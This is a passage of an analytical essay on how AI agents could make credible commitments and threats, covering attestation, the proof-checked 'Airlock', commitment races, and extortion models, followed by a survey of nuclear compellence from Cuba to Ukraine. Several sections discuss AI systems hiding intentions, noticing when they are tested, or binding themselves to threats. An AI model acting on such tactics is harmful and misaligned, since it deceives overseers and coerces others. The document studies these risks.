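Attestation identifies the code that is running but does not show what it will do. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) points out that someone who wants to keep their code secret can prove that some program ran correctly, but attestation alone cannot prove that the program has any particular property. A zero-knowledge proof, which establishes a fact without revealing the information behind it, could show that a piece of code has the property, but not that the other agent is running that code. One proposed remedy is to have a language model inspect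 the secret code inside the protected hardware and publish a verdict tied to that exact version of the code.

These tools currently have limited reach. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026) reports that the required hardware is unavailable in most online language model services. According to *VET Your Agent* (2025), cryptographic proofs are practical for small components but not as the main way to verify models with billions of parameters.

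*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) proposes running an agent inside a sealed environment, the Airlock, which controls its only channel to the outside world. Before each action, the agent must supply a mathematical proof that the action respects an agreed contract, and the Airlock blocks the action if the proof fails. The parties therefore don't need to understand the agent itself. In the paper's example, a family hires a travel agency's AI, which cannot spend more than €2,000 or send a passport to anyone except the consulate, whatever its intentions. The parties still have to trust the Airlock's software and the descriptions of what the agent's tools do in the world.

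A system that blocks actions could be more useful for the assurance in an extortion attempt than for the threat. It could stop Alice's agent from pressing the button once Bob had paid, but the threat requires something to happen if Bob refuses. The Airlock can take some steps by itself, such as refunding a deposit at a deadline, so a threatener might adapt the idea. Ciliberto and colleagues designed it, however, to enforce agreements that both parties want.

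### Ways for AI systems to commit, and their limits

A 2020 forum post, *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios*, surveys how transformative AI systems might make commitments to each other in a world where none of them dominates. It evaluates each approach on whether it suits many kinds of commitment, whether it depends on a particular AI design, and whether it requires too many resources.

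Program games are an idealised version of mutually transparent architectures. Early writers on AI safety often imagined advanced AI as an elegant design that another intelligent system could read. Developers instead got results by training large neural networks, which are hard to interpret. Even a readable agent could have changed its surroundings before the inspection, for example by setting up a device that will later free it from its promise. A more competent agent might also hide its intentions from a less competent one.

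The post raises the possibility that AI systems will be worse at commitment than people. Humans share an evolutionary history and have adapted to read one another, while two AI systems trained by different methods may have little in common. *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* predicts similar trouble between AI and people, partly because uninterpretable systems make it hard for either side to judge the other. A commenter on the 2020 post was more hopeful that one large network could check another, and thought scrutinising a network might be easier than disguising its intentions. Another suggested that networks could simulate each other in invented situations, such as a chance to betray someone. That would work only if the simulated network could not tell it was being tested.

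If the pessimists are right, the first AI systems with superhuman abilities in other areas could be poor at making commitments. The post suggests that they might later redesign themselves to be more transparent in order to gain from trade. Superhuman intelligence and a superhuman ability to make commitments could therefore arrive at different times.

Several AI systems would overcome the problem of opacity by jointly building a central arbiter, a much more capable system that would judge whether each of them meant what it promised. No single builder could easily bias the arbiter if all of them watched its construction. However, it might need to be vastly more capable than the systems it judged, and its cost could exceed the gains from the agreements it made possible. The post gives the example of researchers, who still cannot fully explain the behaviour of a worm with 302 neurons. A commenter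 objected that the researchers know only how the neurons are connected, not how strong the connections are.

Networks of trust would take fewer resources. If A trusts B because they share components, and B trusts C because of past dealings, then B can vouch for an agreement between A and C. This works only if the right links already exist.

Automatic devices are simple enough for outsiders to understand. A company can make an irreversible investment, and an army can mobilise troops that would be too hard to recall. Such devices cannot represent complicated agreements, and they respond badly to events their makers did not foresee.

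Delegating a decision, for instance to a manager whose job is to keep a company in a market regardless of profit, makes a commitment credible only if others believe that the delegate really has different incentives and that nobody will overrule it. An AI system could train a delegate for one negotiation and let the other side watch the training, but enforcing the result would probably require a more general agent.

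Repeated dealings let agents build a reputation, but this works least well when the stakes are rising, because an agent can behave honestly in small matters to prepare for one large betrayal. It also works badly in a contest that may eliminate the other players, because they may never get a chance to punish the cheat.

### Whether elaborate mechanisms favour cooperation

The post tentatively concludes that it should be easier to commit to cooperation than to threats, because many of these methods need some work from the party who is supposed to believe the commitment. Someone who hopes to gain from a deal will inspect code or help pay for an arbiter, while a target has little reason to help make a threat more convincing. The exception is the "dumber mechanisms", mainly simple automatic devices, which suit destructive threats but cannot represent complex trades.

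This seems right for mechanisms that the parties have to build or join together. The members of a trust network can decline to vouch for an extortionist, and the builders of an arbiter could forbid it to certify threats, as the post recommends. It is less convincing for mechanisms that a threatener can set up alone. Alice could rewrite her agent, run it on attested hardware and publish the proof, which Bob would only have to check. In one version of the design by Ciliberto and colleagues, two parties sign a contract, but in another a single owner binds their own agent.

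Bob might still refuse to look at the proof, but this protects him only if Alice knows in advance that he will refuse and lets that deter her. Once she has bound herself, refusing to look doesn't stop the button. If bluffers seldom offer a proof, for fear that somebody will check, the offer itself is evidence that Bob should take seriously without checking. If his critical risk is very low, he doesn't need anything close to full verification.

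A target that is considering payment also has a reason to help verify the extortionist's promise not to carry out the threat if paid. A crude device is poorly suited to making this promise believable, because it would have to recognise the payment and then become permanently harmless. The most effective extortion might therefore combine a simple device that makes the threat believable with an elaborate one that, with the target's help, makes the promise believable.

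People already have simple commitment devices. Machine commitment could add a way to attach precise conditions to threats and to prove those conditions to a stranger.

### The race to commit first

An agent that can bind itself has a reason to do so before others do. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other and each can swerve or go straight. In Clifton's version, each driver gets 0 if both swerve and −10 if they crash. If only one swerves, that driver gets −1 and the other gets 1. Going straight is the better choice for a driver who thinks the other has less than a 10 percent chance of going straight. A driver who visibly throws out the steering wheel first wins, because the other must then choose between −1 and −10, but if both throw out their wheels at the same moment, they crash.

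Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, applies this to "consequentialists", meaning agents that look only at the expected consequences of their actions and ignore how a situation came about. He calls them both bullies and cowards because they make threats whenever they expect the target to yield, and they yield to credible threats unless their reputation matters enough. Whoever commits first can therefore control much of what the others do.

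"First" here refers to the order in which agents learn about each other, which can differ from the chronological order of events. An agent might work out what another has committed to by thinking about it, and then feel pressure to adapt. So it has a reason to make its own commitments before thinking about the other agent's, even if the two will not meet for years. But if it commits early, it has less knowledge to base its commitments on.

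In Kokotajlo's example, two AGIs each decide to punish anyone who bullies them, but they define bullying differently. One treats any demand beyond the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, and the other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. The Nash solution maximises the product of the two parties' gains, while the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each party the same fraction of the most it could gain. Suppose they have $100 to divide and the second party has no use for more than $50. The Nash solution gives each party $50. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives the first $66.67 and the second $33.33, which is two-thirds of each party's maximum. If the first party insists on $66.67 and the second on $50, they will fight, although each has resolved only to resist unfair demands.

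DiGiovanni gives a simpler example. Two AIs want the same resource, and each can lock a successor into demanding 60 percent of it. Each needs time to verify what the other has done, so both may lock in the demand before seeing that the other has done the same.

Two AIs can each choose sensibly and still both end up with nothing. Suppose each can lock in a demand for 60 percent of a resource. An uncommitted AI would accept the remaining 40 percent from a committed one, two uncommitted AIs would split the resource evenly, and two committed AIs would end up in conflict and get nothing. If r is the chance that the other AI locks in its demand, locking in gives an average of 60 × (1 − r) percent, and waiting gives 40 × r + 50 × (1 − r) percent. Locking in is better whenever r is below 0.2. If each AI puts the chance at 15 percent, both lock in and both get nothing. A larger demand can be worth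 locking in at a higher risk. If the demand were 90 percent and an uncommitted AI would still accept the remaining 10, locking in would be better for any r below 0.8.

Each AI could demand 60 percent unless it finds that the other has made an incompatible commitment, but DiGiovanni explains why this remedy may fail. If an AI's rivals can see that it will withdraw when challenged, they can exploit it by making high demands, so it may prefer to stay firm. The choice between firm and revocable commitments is therefore another game of Chicken. With the numbers above, an AI that makes a revocable demand gets 40 percent against a firm rival, while two firm AIs get nothing.

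A shared commitment system could impose a waiting period before any commitment became binding, so that the parties could discover clashes first. This would work only if nobody could commit credibly outside the system. Clifton and colleagues suggest layered commitments, in which a clash at one level leads to another round of bargaining. Safe Pareto improvements are a related safeguard that makes failed bargaining less harmful. Clifton and colleagues stress that better verification cannot remove the whole problem, since agents will sometimes have to commit while uncertain about others' commitments.

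### How the race differs from nuclear brinkmanship

Nuclear crises are also commonly modelled as Chicken, but they usually unfold more slowly. Moving forces or preparing weapons takes time, and each side can respond to what the other has done. An AI system might alter its code or launch a successor in seconds. DiGiovanni's example requires only that the system can make such a change faster than others can verify it.

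Preparations for nuclear war also leave physical traces. Clifton notes that a country that closely monitors another will probably detect an attempt to build a doomsday device, and mentions the Treaty on Open Skies, under which states allowed observation flights over their territory. A change in software may leave no trace that outsiders can see. But transparency also helps the side making a commitment, because a driver in a game of chicken gains nothing by throwing out the steering wheel if the other driver can't see it. Monitoring helps most when it reveals a commitment while the other side can still adapt or object, and after that it may only confirm that both sides are bound.

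The Cold War had two main opponents who knew of each other and had decades to learn how the other behaved. Races between AI systems could involve many parties, some of which do not yet know that the others exist. Each additional party could make an incompatible demand, and an understanding between two of them might not bind a third.

The largest difference between a commitment race and Schelling's brinkmanship is that each party in the race gains its advantage by giving up the ability to back down. Once two incompatible commitments are in place, a collision is certain, whereas in brinkmanship either side can usually end the crisis by backing down before an accident happens. Automatic retaliation, such as the launch system the Soviet Union reportedly built, makes nuclear standoffs more like commitment races. But the nuclear powers mostly kept the ability to back down, so decades without nuclear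 war are only weak evidence that AI systems would avoid collisions.

### Whether capable agents would avoid the race

One objection is that any agent capable enough to be dangerous would foresee the clash between incompatible commitments. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, has proposed a way to bargain with agents that have different standards of fairness. An agent that considers an even split fair could accept a demand for 60 percent with a probability slightly below five-sixths. The agent making the demand would then get slightly less than 50 percent on average, so it would gain nothing by committing to the higher demand. If all capable agents reasoned this way, none would gain by committing first.

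The forum post *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) was even more optimistic. It originally argued that a superintelligent AI could easily resist influence by not simulating the other party until it had made its own commitment. Within days, its author reported a potentially fatal flaw and weakened the claim to say that the proposed method could keep a small overlap between commitments from escalating into disaster.

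Kokotajlo accepts that agents have a motive to think longer before they bind themselves. But each also benefits from committing before the others, so an AGI might commit while it is less wise than it will later become. He also responds to the objection that brutal threats and costly fights are rare among people. He replies that they do happen, especially where there is no effective government, and that a machine can make a devastating commitment by altering its code. Its threats may also be harder to punish, and it may care less about its reputation. He is not certain that the problem is big, though he later called it one of the most important things to think about.

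Clifton and colleagues give a more specific reason to worry about the early period of advanced AI. The ability to start a destructive conflict might come well before the ability to inspect an opponent or build a transparent successor. Agents that could develop these safeguards might also fear falling behind while they did so. The optimistic argument is therefore strongest for mature systems that have had time to think and that expect others to reason similarly, and weaker for early systems or for people who use AI to bind themselves.

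Yudkowsky's policy also has a drawback. Against an agent already bound to demand 60 percent, it leads to conflict about one time in six. The policy is a good way to discourage future demands, but it doesn't undo a demand that an agent has already committed to.

### Whether better commitment helps the threatener or the target

A better ability to commit can increase the number of threats that people or AI systems carry out, even if perfect commitment and disclosure would reduce it. Clifton and colleagues warn that more credible commitments could embolden actors to threaten others more often, causing greater losses overall.

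In a model of Alice's original threat, the worst outcomes occur when threats are credible enough to be worth making but many targets still doubt them. Suppose that she really can bind herself, that her targets believe this with probability p, and that their critical risks are spread evenly between 0 and 1. A share p of them will then pay. A threat is worthwhile for Alice only if the chance of payment is above one-third, so she makes none while p is lower. If better verification raises p to 0.4, she starts making threats and has to carry out 60 percent of them. If p rises to 0.9, she carries out only 10 percent, because most targets pay.

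Some targets may also bind themselves to refuse. If one in ten has done so and Alice cannot tell which ones, she will carry out at least 10 percent of her threats even when everyone believes her. If she can tell, she will not threaten those targets.

Miller and colleagues suggest that an AGI could make itself a poor target by giving itself a large penalty for yielding to blackmail, but they note that blackmail would be hard to define. An opponent who insists on $80 out of $100 seems close to a blackmailer, but one who asks for $50 may be reasonable, and a barista who withholds a coffee until the customer pays $3.95 is engaged in ordinary trade. The threatener's commitment can be much simpler than the target's, since a device only has to cause harm if the money doesn't arrive.

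A target can get its commitment noticed more easily than a threatener can. Carrying out a failed threat leaves the threatener worse off, so it normally wants to know beforehand whether the target can yield, while the target may prefer not to examine the threatener's code. A threatener can remove the target's advantage by committing to its threat without checking the target first, but it then ends up worse off whenever it meets a target that will not yield.

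Better commitment thus favours whichever side, threatener or target, first binds itself in a way that the other notices. A target can adopt a policy of refusing to give in before any threatener appears, but a threatener can build a successor that ignores such policies. If that successor threatens a target committed to refusing, the target will refuse and the successor will carry out the threat.

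## Nuclear threats since 1945

Since 1945, a few governments have been able to threaten the deaths of millions of people. Even an all-out nuclear war would fall far short of an s-risk, but no other human threats have come as close in scale. The governments that made these threats faced the same problem as Alice with her button. Carrying out the threat would usually be ruinous for them, so an opponent who knew this had reason to doubt that they would do it. They had no source code that an opponent could read, so they relied on alerts, speeches, chains of command and, in one case, a partly automatic launch system to make their threats credible.

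### Why compellence is harder than deterrence

Most nuclear threats have been meant to deter. In 2017, for example, North Korea made nuclear threats to discourage an American attack. Theorists have long thought that compellence, which includes extortion, is harder than deterrence. Downes and Glaser (2024) note in *Compelling with the Bomb?* that empirical studies have found the same.

Schelling gave part of the explanation. A deterrent threat can stay in place for decades, and the target complies by doing nothing, so it never has to admit that the threat influenced it. A compellent threat needs a deadline, and the target has to give in visibly.

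Sechser and Fuhrmann (2017), in *Standoffs*, add that nuclear weapons are poorly suited to seizing what a government demands, since a nuclear attack might destroy a disputed city that troops could capture. Using the weapons would also bring sanctions, isolation and new enemies. A government fighting for its survival might accept those consequences, but one that demands a piece of territory or a change of policy seldom has so much at stake. This last point applies especially to extortion, because an extortionist would have no reason to do the harm if it had not made the demand.

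### Cuba in 1962

In October 1962, the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba. President John F. Kennedy demanded their removal, ordered a naval blockade and prepared an invasion. He also raised the alert level of American nuclear forces twice, the second time to DEFCON 2, one step below the highest.

Kennedy believed that a nuclear war would do the United States far more damage than the Soviet missiles in Cuba were worth, so a simple threat to start one would have been hard to believe. He could, however, use ships and bombers to make such a war more likely without anyone choosing it. Schelling called this kind of threat one that "leaves something to chance."

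In the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, American pressure seems to have worked mainly because the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, expected an invasion. By 25 October he had concluded that he could not keep the missiles in Cuba without a war, and that the war would become nuclear. According to Downes and Glaser, news of the DEFCON 2 alert reached Moscow too late to influence that decision. After it arrived, Khrushchev offered to withdraw the missiles in exchange for only a promise not to invade Cuba. When the Americans still had not attacked, he judged an invasion less imminent and also asked them to remove their Jupiter missiles from Turkey.

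Both leaders were also losing some control over events. On 27 October, Soviet officers in Cuba shot down an American spy plane without Moscow's approval, and another American plane strayed into Soviet airspace. The same day, American naval crews dropped practice depth charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface, not knowing it carried a nuclear torpedo. By some accounts, its captain wanted to fire the torpedo and another officer, Vasily Arkhipov, dissuaded him.

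The danger would have remained even if every subordinate had obeyed. Pauly and McDermott argue that a leader in full control might still carry out an irrational nuclear threat because of emotion or psychological bias. On their account, brinkmanship can work even when nobody has given up control over the weapons.

To end the crisis, Khrushchev removed the missiles, and Kennedy publicly promised not to invade Cuba and secretly agreed to take the Jupiter missiles out of Turkey. Kennedy had made a catastrophic threat believable enough to get most of what he wanted without a commitment device, but he had to expose his own country to the same catastrophe. A threatener that was safe from the harm it threatened would have much less to lose by running such a risk.

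### Nixon's secret alert of 1969

Seven years later, Richard Nixon tried another of Ellsberg's methods, appearing irrational. He wanted North Vietnam to accept a settlement of the Vietnam War and had privately warned its leader, Ho Chi Minh, of measures "of great consequence and force" unless there was a breakthrough by 1 November 1969. After Ho rebuffed him, Nixon ordered a nuclear alert, hoping to frighten the Soviet Union into putting pressure on its ally.

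The alert ran from 13 to 30 October. The air force cancelled training flights and put more bombers on alert. On 27 October, 18 B-52 bombers loaded with nuclear weapons left the western United States and flew towards the Soviet Union, staying in the air for 18 hours (Suri, *Richard Nixon's Secret Plan to Bring Peace to Vietnam*). The American public knew nothing about the operation, and *Nixon's Nuclear Ploy* (Burr and Kimball 2002) was still revealing documents about it more than thirty years later.

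According to a memorandum published by the National Security Archive, Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, told a defence official in 1972 that the president wanted his opponents to suspect that "we might be 'crazy'" and ready to escalate much further.

Sagan and Suri (2003), in *The Madman Nuclear Alert*, judged Nixon's nuclear alert both ineffective and dangerous. Nixon kept the alert small because he wanted Soviet leaders to notice it but not Americans. Downes and Glaser think its small size made it look like a bluff. He also failed to connect it clearly to his demand, so even a frightened Soviet leader would have had trouble working out what to concede.

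The Federation of American Scientists' *Purpose of 1969 Nuclear Alert Remains a Mystery* reports that even after the Cold War, official State Department historians with full access to the classified record could not definitively explain the alert. Nixon may have been applying pressure over Vietnam, or trying to deter a Soviet nuclear strike on China during the two countries' border conflict. While the bombers were still flying, the CIA reported no sign of acute Soviet concern.

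Nixon's own commanders did not know the operation's objectives either. General Earle Wheeler, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote afterwards that he could hardly measure its success without knowing them. Officers resisted or ignored some of the president's orders and carried out others more vigorously than he had asked, in ways that suited their own organisations. *The Madman Nuclear Alert* describes the result as only loosely coupled to what Nixon had ordered. A threatener that acts through a large organisation may therefore send a different signal from the one it intended, or run risks it did not choose.

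Kissinger later denied that there had been a madman theory and said that the operation was designed to be safe. A safe design would have given the Soviet Union less to fear, and a bomber crash or a Soviet overreaction could still have caused a disaster.

### The doomsday machine and Perimeter

An automatic device would retaliate even if the leader of a ruined country hesitated or a general disobeyed. In *On Thermonuclear War* (1960), the strategist Herman Kahn imagined a doomsday machine that could destroy all human life. A computer would set it off if its sensors detected, say, five nuclear explosions over the United States. Kahn thought the machine might deter very well but rejected it because, if it failed, it would kill too many people with too little human control.

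Kahn also considered using such a machine against lesser offences. The United States would give the Soviet Union a list of forbidden acts, and the machine would destroy the world if it detected one. He expected the Soviet Union to build its own machine with a different list, an early version of a commitment race in which a disagreement about what the lists meant could kill everybody.

The Soviet Union built something less extreme. Its Perimeter system, often called the "Dead Hand", entered service in the mid-1980s. Former Soviet officers have described how it was meant to work:

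1. In a crisis, the leadership would activate the system.
2. Sensors would look for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, such as flashes, shock waves and radiation.
3. If they found such signs and communication with the high command had failed, a small crew in a protected bunker would gain the authority to launch.
4. The crew could send up command rockets, which would broadcast launch orders to the surviving nuclear missiles as they flew over the country.

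Soviet planners reportedly considered and rejected a version of Perimeter without a crew. The system came close to automatic retaliation, but a few officers could still have refused to launch.

The Soviet government kept Perimeter secret, and the American analyst Bruce Blair described it publicly only in 1993, after the Soviet Union had collapsed. A commitment cannot deter an adversary who does not know about it, and keeping one secret is the central mistake in Stanley Kubrick's 1964 film *Dr. Strangelove*. One explanation for the secrecy is that Perimeter was meant to influence Soviet leaders. Leaders who knew that retaliation would follow even if they were killed had less reason to launch on the first ambiguous sign of an attack, the danger that had worried Ellsberg.

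Russia has since been more open about Perimeter. The commander of its missile forces confirmed in 2011 that it still existed. In July 2025 the former president Dmitry Medvedev alluded to the "Dead Hand" during an online quarrel with Donald Trump, who replied by announcing that he had ordered two nuclear submarines to move.

Perimeter required sensors, radios and rockets but no advanced AI, so governments could already come close to binding themselves to inflict enormous harm forty years ago. Proving such a commitment to an opponent was harder, because a detailed description might have convinced the Americans but might also have helped them disable the system. Perimeter's task of recognising a nuclear attack was also simpler than that of a machine for extortion, which would have to judge whether the target had met a demand.

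### Do nuclear states get their way more often?

Political scientists have tried to answer this question with larger collections of cases, and they disagree.

Sechser and Fuhrmann used a data set of 210 compellent threats that states made between 1918 and 2001. Some threats came from several states, so the data contain 242 pairs of challenger and target. In 49 of these pairs, the challenger had nuclear weapons. They counted a threat as a success only if the target met all the demands and the challenger did not have to use force.

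Threats by nuclear challengers succeeded 20 percent of the time, and threats by non-nuclear challengers 32 percent. The rate was 16 percent when only the challenger had nuclear weapons and 33 percent in all other cases. When Sechser and Fuhrmann adjusted for the conventional military balance, the stakes and other factors, they estimated a 29 percent chance of success with nuclear weapons and 41 percent without them. That difference was not statistically significant, so the gaps do not mean that nuclear weapons made threats weaker. Sechser and Fuhrmann also found no nuclear advantage when they used looser definitions of success or different measures of nuclear strength.

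Nuclear states also did not seem to take more risks than other challengers. They mobilised troops or made some other show of force in 78 percent of cases, compared with 74 percent for the others.

In *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve*, Kroenig (2013) argued that a state with a larger nuclear arsenal than its opponent expects to lose less in a nuclear war, so it can run a greater risk of one and will more often prevail. He studied 52 pairs of nuclear-armed states in 20 crises and found that the side with more weapons was more likely to achieve its goals. An earlier study by Kyle Beardsley and Victor Asal found that nuclear states did better against opponents without nuclear weapons.

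The two sides counted different kinds of events. Kroenig took his cases from the International Crisis Behavior data set, and Sechser and Fuhrmann object that about 85 percent of the crises in it contain no coercive threat. In 1964, for example, Belgian paratroopers flew in American planes to free hostages in the Congo. The Soviet Union denounced the operation, and the data set records an American victory and a Soviet defeat, though neither had demanded anything of the other. The data set also mixes successful threats with successful wars. The United States won the Gulf War of 1991, but its threat had failed to make Iraq leave Kuwait.

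In an online debate, Kroenig (2013) said he suspected a flaw in how Sechser and Fuhrmann's data set classified its cases. In some of their supplementary tests, states with weaker conventional or nuclear forces seemed to make more successful threats, which he found implausible. One reader suggested that weak states might make threats only when the odds favour them, but Kroenig replied that the supplementary tests had ruled this out. He also complained that Sechser and Fuhrmann treated the problem of credibility as settling the argument, when theorists such as Schelling had spent decades working out how states could overcome it.

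His own result has not held up well. Higgins et al. reanalysed it in *Survivability Not Superiority* and called it "extremely unrobust" because it disappeared under other reasonable ways of classifying the cases and modelling the data. *How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (2019) offers a reason for such instability: nuclear crises work in several different ways, so the average depends heavily on which crises a researcher includes.

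A more basic problem is that neither side was mainly studying nuclear threats. Downes and Glaser found that only 12 percent of the nuclear challengers' threats in Sechser and Fuhrmann's data involved a threat to use nuclear weapons, compared with 17 percent in Kroenig's cases and 6 percent in Beardsley and Asal's. Sechser and Fuhrmann acknowledge this and say they were testing whether merely having nuclear weapons helps. Their result is good evidence that it doesn't help much. In 1968, for instance, North Korea captured an American spy ship, the *Pueblo*, and defied demands to release it. If a nuclear attack would have been 10,000 times as bad for North Korea as giving up the ship, its critical risk was one in 10,000, and it evidently thought the danger was smaller than that.

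Downes and Glaser looked instead for cases in which a state demanded a change and backed the demand with a nuclear threat, in words or by its actions. They found only ten such threats since 1945:

| Threatener and target | Year | Demand | Did the threat work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, Japan | 1945 | Surrender | Yes, at least in part |
| Soviet Union, Britain and France | 1956 | Stop the attack on Egypt | No; they stopped mainly because of American economic pressure |
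| Soviet Union, Western powers | 1958 | Leave West Berlin | No |
| Soviet Union, Western powers | 1961 | Leave West Berlin | No |
| United States, Soviet Union | 1962 | Remove missiles from Cuba | Yes, with American concessions |
| Soviet Union, China | June 1969 | Resume border talks | No |
| Soviet Union, China | August 1969 | Resume border talks | Yes |
| United States, Soviet Union and North Vietnam | October 1969 | End the Vietnam War | No |
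| United States, Egypt | 1973 | Drop a request for American and Soviet troops | No |
| India, Pakistan | 2001–02 | Stop supporting terrorists | No; Pakistan made only superficial concessions |

Each success has a complication. The United States had already destroyed Hiroshima when it threatened Japan with more atomic bombs, so Japanese leaders hardly doubted the threat, but the Soviet Union also attacked Japan three days after Hiroshima. China agreed to talks after Soviet diplomats asked other governments how they would react to a strike on Chinese nuclear facilities and after the head of the CIA leaked the news. Chinese leaders feared an imminent attack, but they conceded nothing about the border in the talks.

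The failures suggest that a huge threat does not frighten a target that thinks it is a bluff. In 1956 the Soviet premier, Nikolai Bulganin, asked the British prime minister how Britain would fare if a stronger state attacked it with "rocket weapons". This was one of the most explicit nuclear threats ever made. But the Soviet Union had little at stake and lacked the means to carry out such a strike, and the British government was not very worried. Over Berlin, Khrushchev kept extending his deadlines, and American officials concluded that they could stand firm.

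A Stimson Center review of a later book by Kroenig observed that conclusions about nuclear leverage depend on a few key cases, and that the Congo is not one of them. The Stimson Center's *Why Strategic Superiority Still Doesn't Matter* (2026) uses declassified records to re-examine four cases favoured by those who believe in superiority: the Cuban missile crisis, the Soviet conflict with China in 1969, the Middle East war of 1973, and the fighting between India and Pakistan at Kargil in 1999. It disputes that a nuclear advantage provided leverage in any of them.

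### When targets expect punishment anyway

Targets that believe a threat may still resist it if they doubt that complying will spare them. In *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage*, the conclusion of his book on coercion, Pauly argues that threateners face an "assurance dilemma", because the steps that make a threat credible and severe often make their promise of restraint less credible.

He describes three ways in which this promise can fail apart from bad faith. A threatener may tie one punishment to several demands, so that meeting one brings no relief. South Africa refused to sign the nuclear non-proliferation treaty in the 1970s and 1980s because it expected the sanctions to continue as long as apartheid did. The threatener may also have allies or domestic rivals who could punish the target on their own. Finally, a concession may reveal something that makes the threatener want more,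 as Saddam Hussein and Muammar Qaddafi feared when they considered disclosing their weapons programmes.

Pauly found that efforts to stop South Africa, Iraq, Libya and Iran from acquiring nuclear weapons were hindered more often by the targets' doubt that complying would spare them punishment than by doubt that the threats were credible. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in 2015, after the United States separated the nuclear sanctions from those over missiles and foreign policy. The threats in these four cases were mostly of sanctions or conventional attack, so the cases are evidence of how targets reason, but not of how well nuclear threats work.

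Japan's attack on the United States in 1941 is Pauly's starkest example of what a target may do without assurance that complying will end the pressure. Japan got about 80 percent of its oil from the United States, which cut off the supply to restrain Japanese expansion in Asia. President Franklin Roosevelt added two conditions when Japanese negotiators offered concessions in late August, and ten more demands when they were ready to comply in November. Japan's leaders came to believe that the embargo would continue whatever they did, and they chose a war they knew they might well lose.

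Pauly also reads the Cuban missile crisis as a success for assurance. Archival research in Moscow indicates that Khrushchev was preparing to accept Kennedy's promise not to invade Cuba even if the American missiles stayed in Turkey. On this reading, Kennedy's threat made Khrushchev want a settlement, and the promise gave him one he could trust. The threat still mattered, since the promise was valuable only because Khrushchev expected an invasion.

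Pauly's ideal threat loses its force when the target complies. In 2016 the Turkish president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, threatened to send Syrian refugees into the European Union unless it gave Turkey billions of euros to look after them. The money itself made the refugees less likely to leave. A threat to create suffering would lack this feature unless the concession somehow reduced the threatener's ability to carry it out.

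### Ukraine and later crises

When Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, President Vladimir Putin warned that outsiders who interfered would face consequences they had never experienced in their history. Three days later, he put Russia's nuclear forces on a special alert. In September, with his army in retreat, he promised to defend Russian territory with every available means, said he was not bluffing, and then annexed four Ukrainian regions. Perkovich (2026), in *How to Assess Nuclear 'Threats' in the Twenty-First Century*, writes that nuclear risk became more prominent that autumn than at any time since the Cuban missile crisis. German researchers compiled a 257-page index of Russia's nuclear statements, and the responses to them, up to June 2023.

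Russia's threats probably had some deterrent effect. NATO countries never sent troops to fight Russia, and for months or years they withheld tanks, fighter aircraft and long-range missiles from Ukraine, partly for fear of escalation. However, before the invasion began, the United States had already ruled out sending troops, so Russia's arsenal may have mattered more than Putin's statements about it.

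Russia's nuclear threats largely failed as compellence. Ukraine did not hand over the annexed regions, and in November 2022 it recaptured the city of Kherson, which Russia had just declared its own. Ukrainian troops entered Russia in August 2024. That November, the United States let Ukraine fire American missiles at targets inside Russia. In response, Putin loosened Russia's published conditions for using nuclear weapons, and Russia fired a new nuclear-capable missile, without a nuclear warhead, at the city of Dnipro, but Western countries kept sending Ukraine arms.

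Downes and Glaser point out that few people at first expected nuclear weapons to matter much in the war in Ukraine, because both Putin and Western leaders thought Russia would win quickly. Once the invasion stalled, Putin had so much at stake that a limited nuclear strike became easier to imagine, and his threats reinforced this impression. Downes and Glaser consider the danger of nuclear compellence in Ukraine significant. Even if the threats failed to win concessions, they could still raise the chance of a disaster.

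Russia also has an assurance problem. Ukraine gave up the Soviet nuclear weapons on its territory in the 1990s in return for promises that Russia broke in 2014 and again in 2022. Ukrainian leaders therefore have little reason to believe that Russia would stop making demands after another concession.

Nuclear weapons also played a part in the fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025. India bombed targets in Pakistan after gunmen killed 26 people in Indian-administered Kashmir. On the fourth day, Pakistan's military said the body in charge of its nuclear weapons would meet, and the defence minister then denied that any meeting was planned. The two countries agreed to a ceasefire the same day. The military's announcement may have alarmed American mediators, but Pakistan had made no clear nuclear demand. India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, said afterwards that India would not tolerate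 nuclear blackmail.

### Threats carried out by mistake

A deterrent threat can lead to disaster even if the target complies, because the threatener may wrongly believe that it hasn't. On 5 October 1960, American radar in Greenland misidentified the moon rising over Norway as a large Soviet missile attack, and North American air defence went on high alert. According to Wikipedia's *Nuclear close calls*, officers doubted the report because Khrushchev was in New York at the time.

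On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, thought a real attack would involve far more missiles and reported a false alarm. The satellites had apparently picked up sunlight reflected from clouds. Petrov used knowledge that the warning system lacked. A fully automatic retaliation system would have removed the safeguard of human judgment, along with the hesitation that makes threats hard to believe.

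Bennett counts thirteen close calls in which a nuclear weapon might have detonated accidentally or without authorisation. During a crisis, the other side might mistake such a detonation for a threat being carried out.

No nuclear threat has been carried out after the target complied, but Pauly describes a conventional case. In 1940 a German commander threatened to bomb Rotterdam unless the city surrendered. To make the threat credible, he ordered his planes to prepare for the raid. The city was surrendering when the bombers arrived, but his order to call them off had reached the air base too late, and they dropped sixty tons of bombs. An extortionist that has to stop a process it has already started could also fail to stop it in time.

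### Limits of the nuclear record

No nuclear state has carried out a nuclear threat against another. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the risk was small. At least two states have had nuclear weapons since 1949, and if the chance of war between nuclear states using those weapons had been 3.8 percent every year, the chance of reaching late 2026 without one would still have been about one in twenty. Because no such threat has been carried out, nobody knows how leaders would behave if a refusal required them to follow through, or whether their officers would obey.

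Ten compellent threats are too few to estimate a success rate reliably. Even if the ten were a random sample of possible threats, three successes would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 7 to 65 percent. The sample is far from random, because leaders choose which threats to make and targets choose which disputes to enter.

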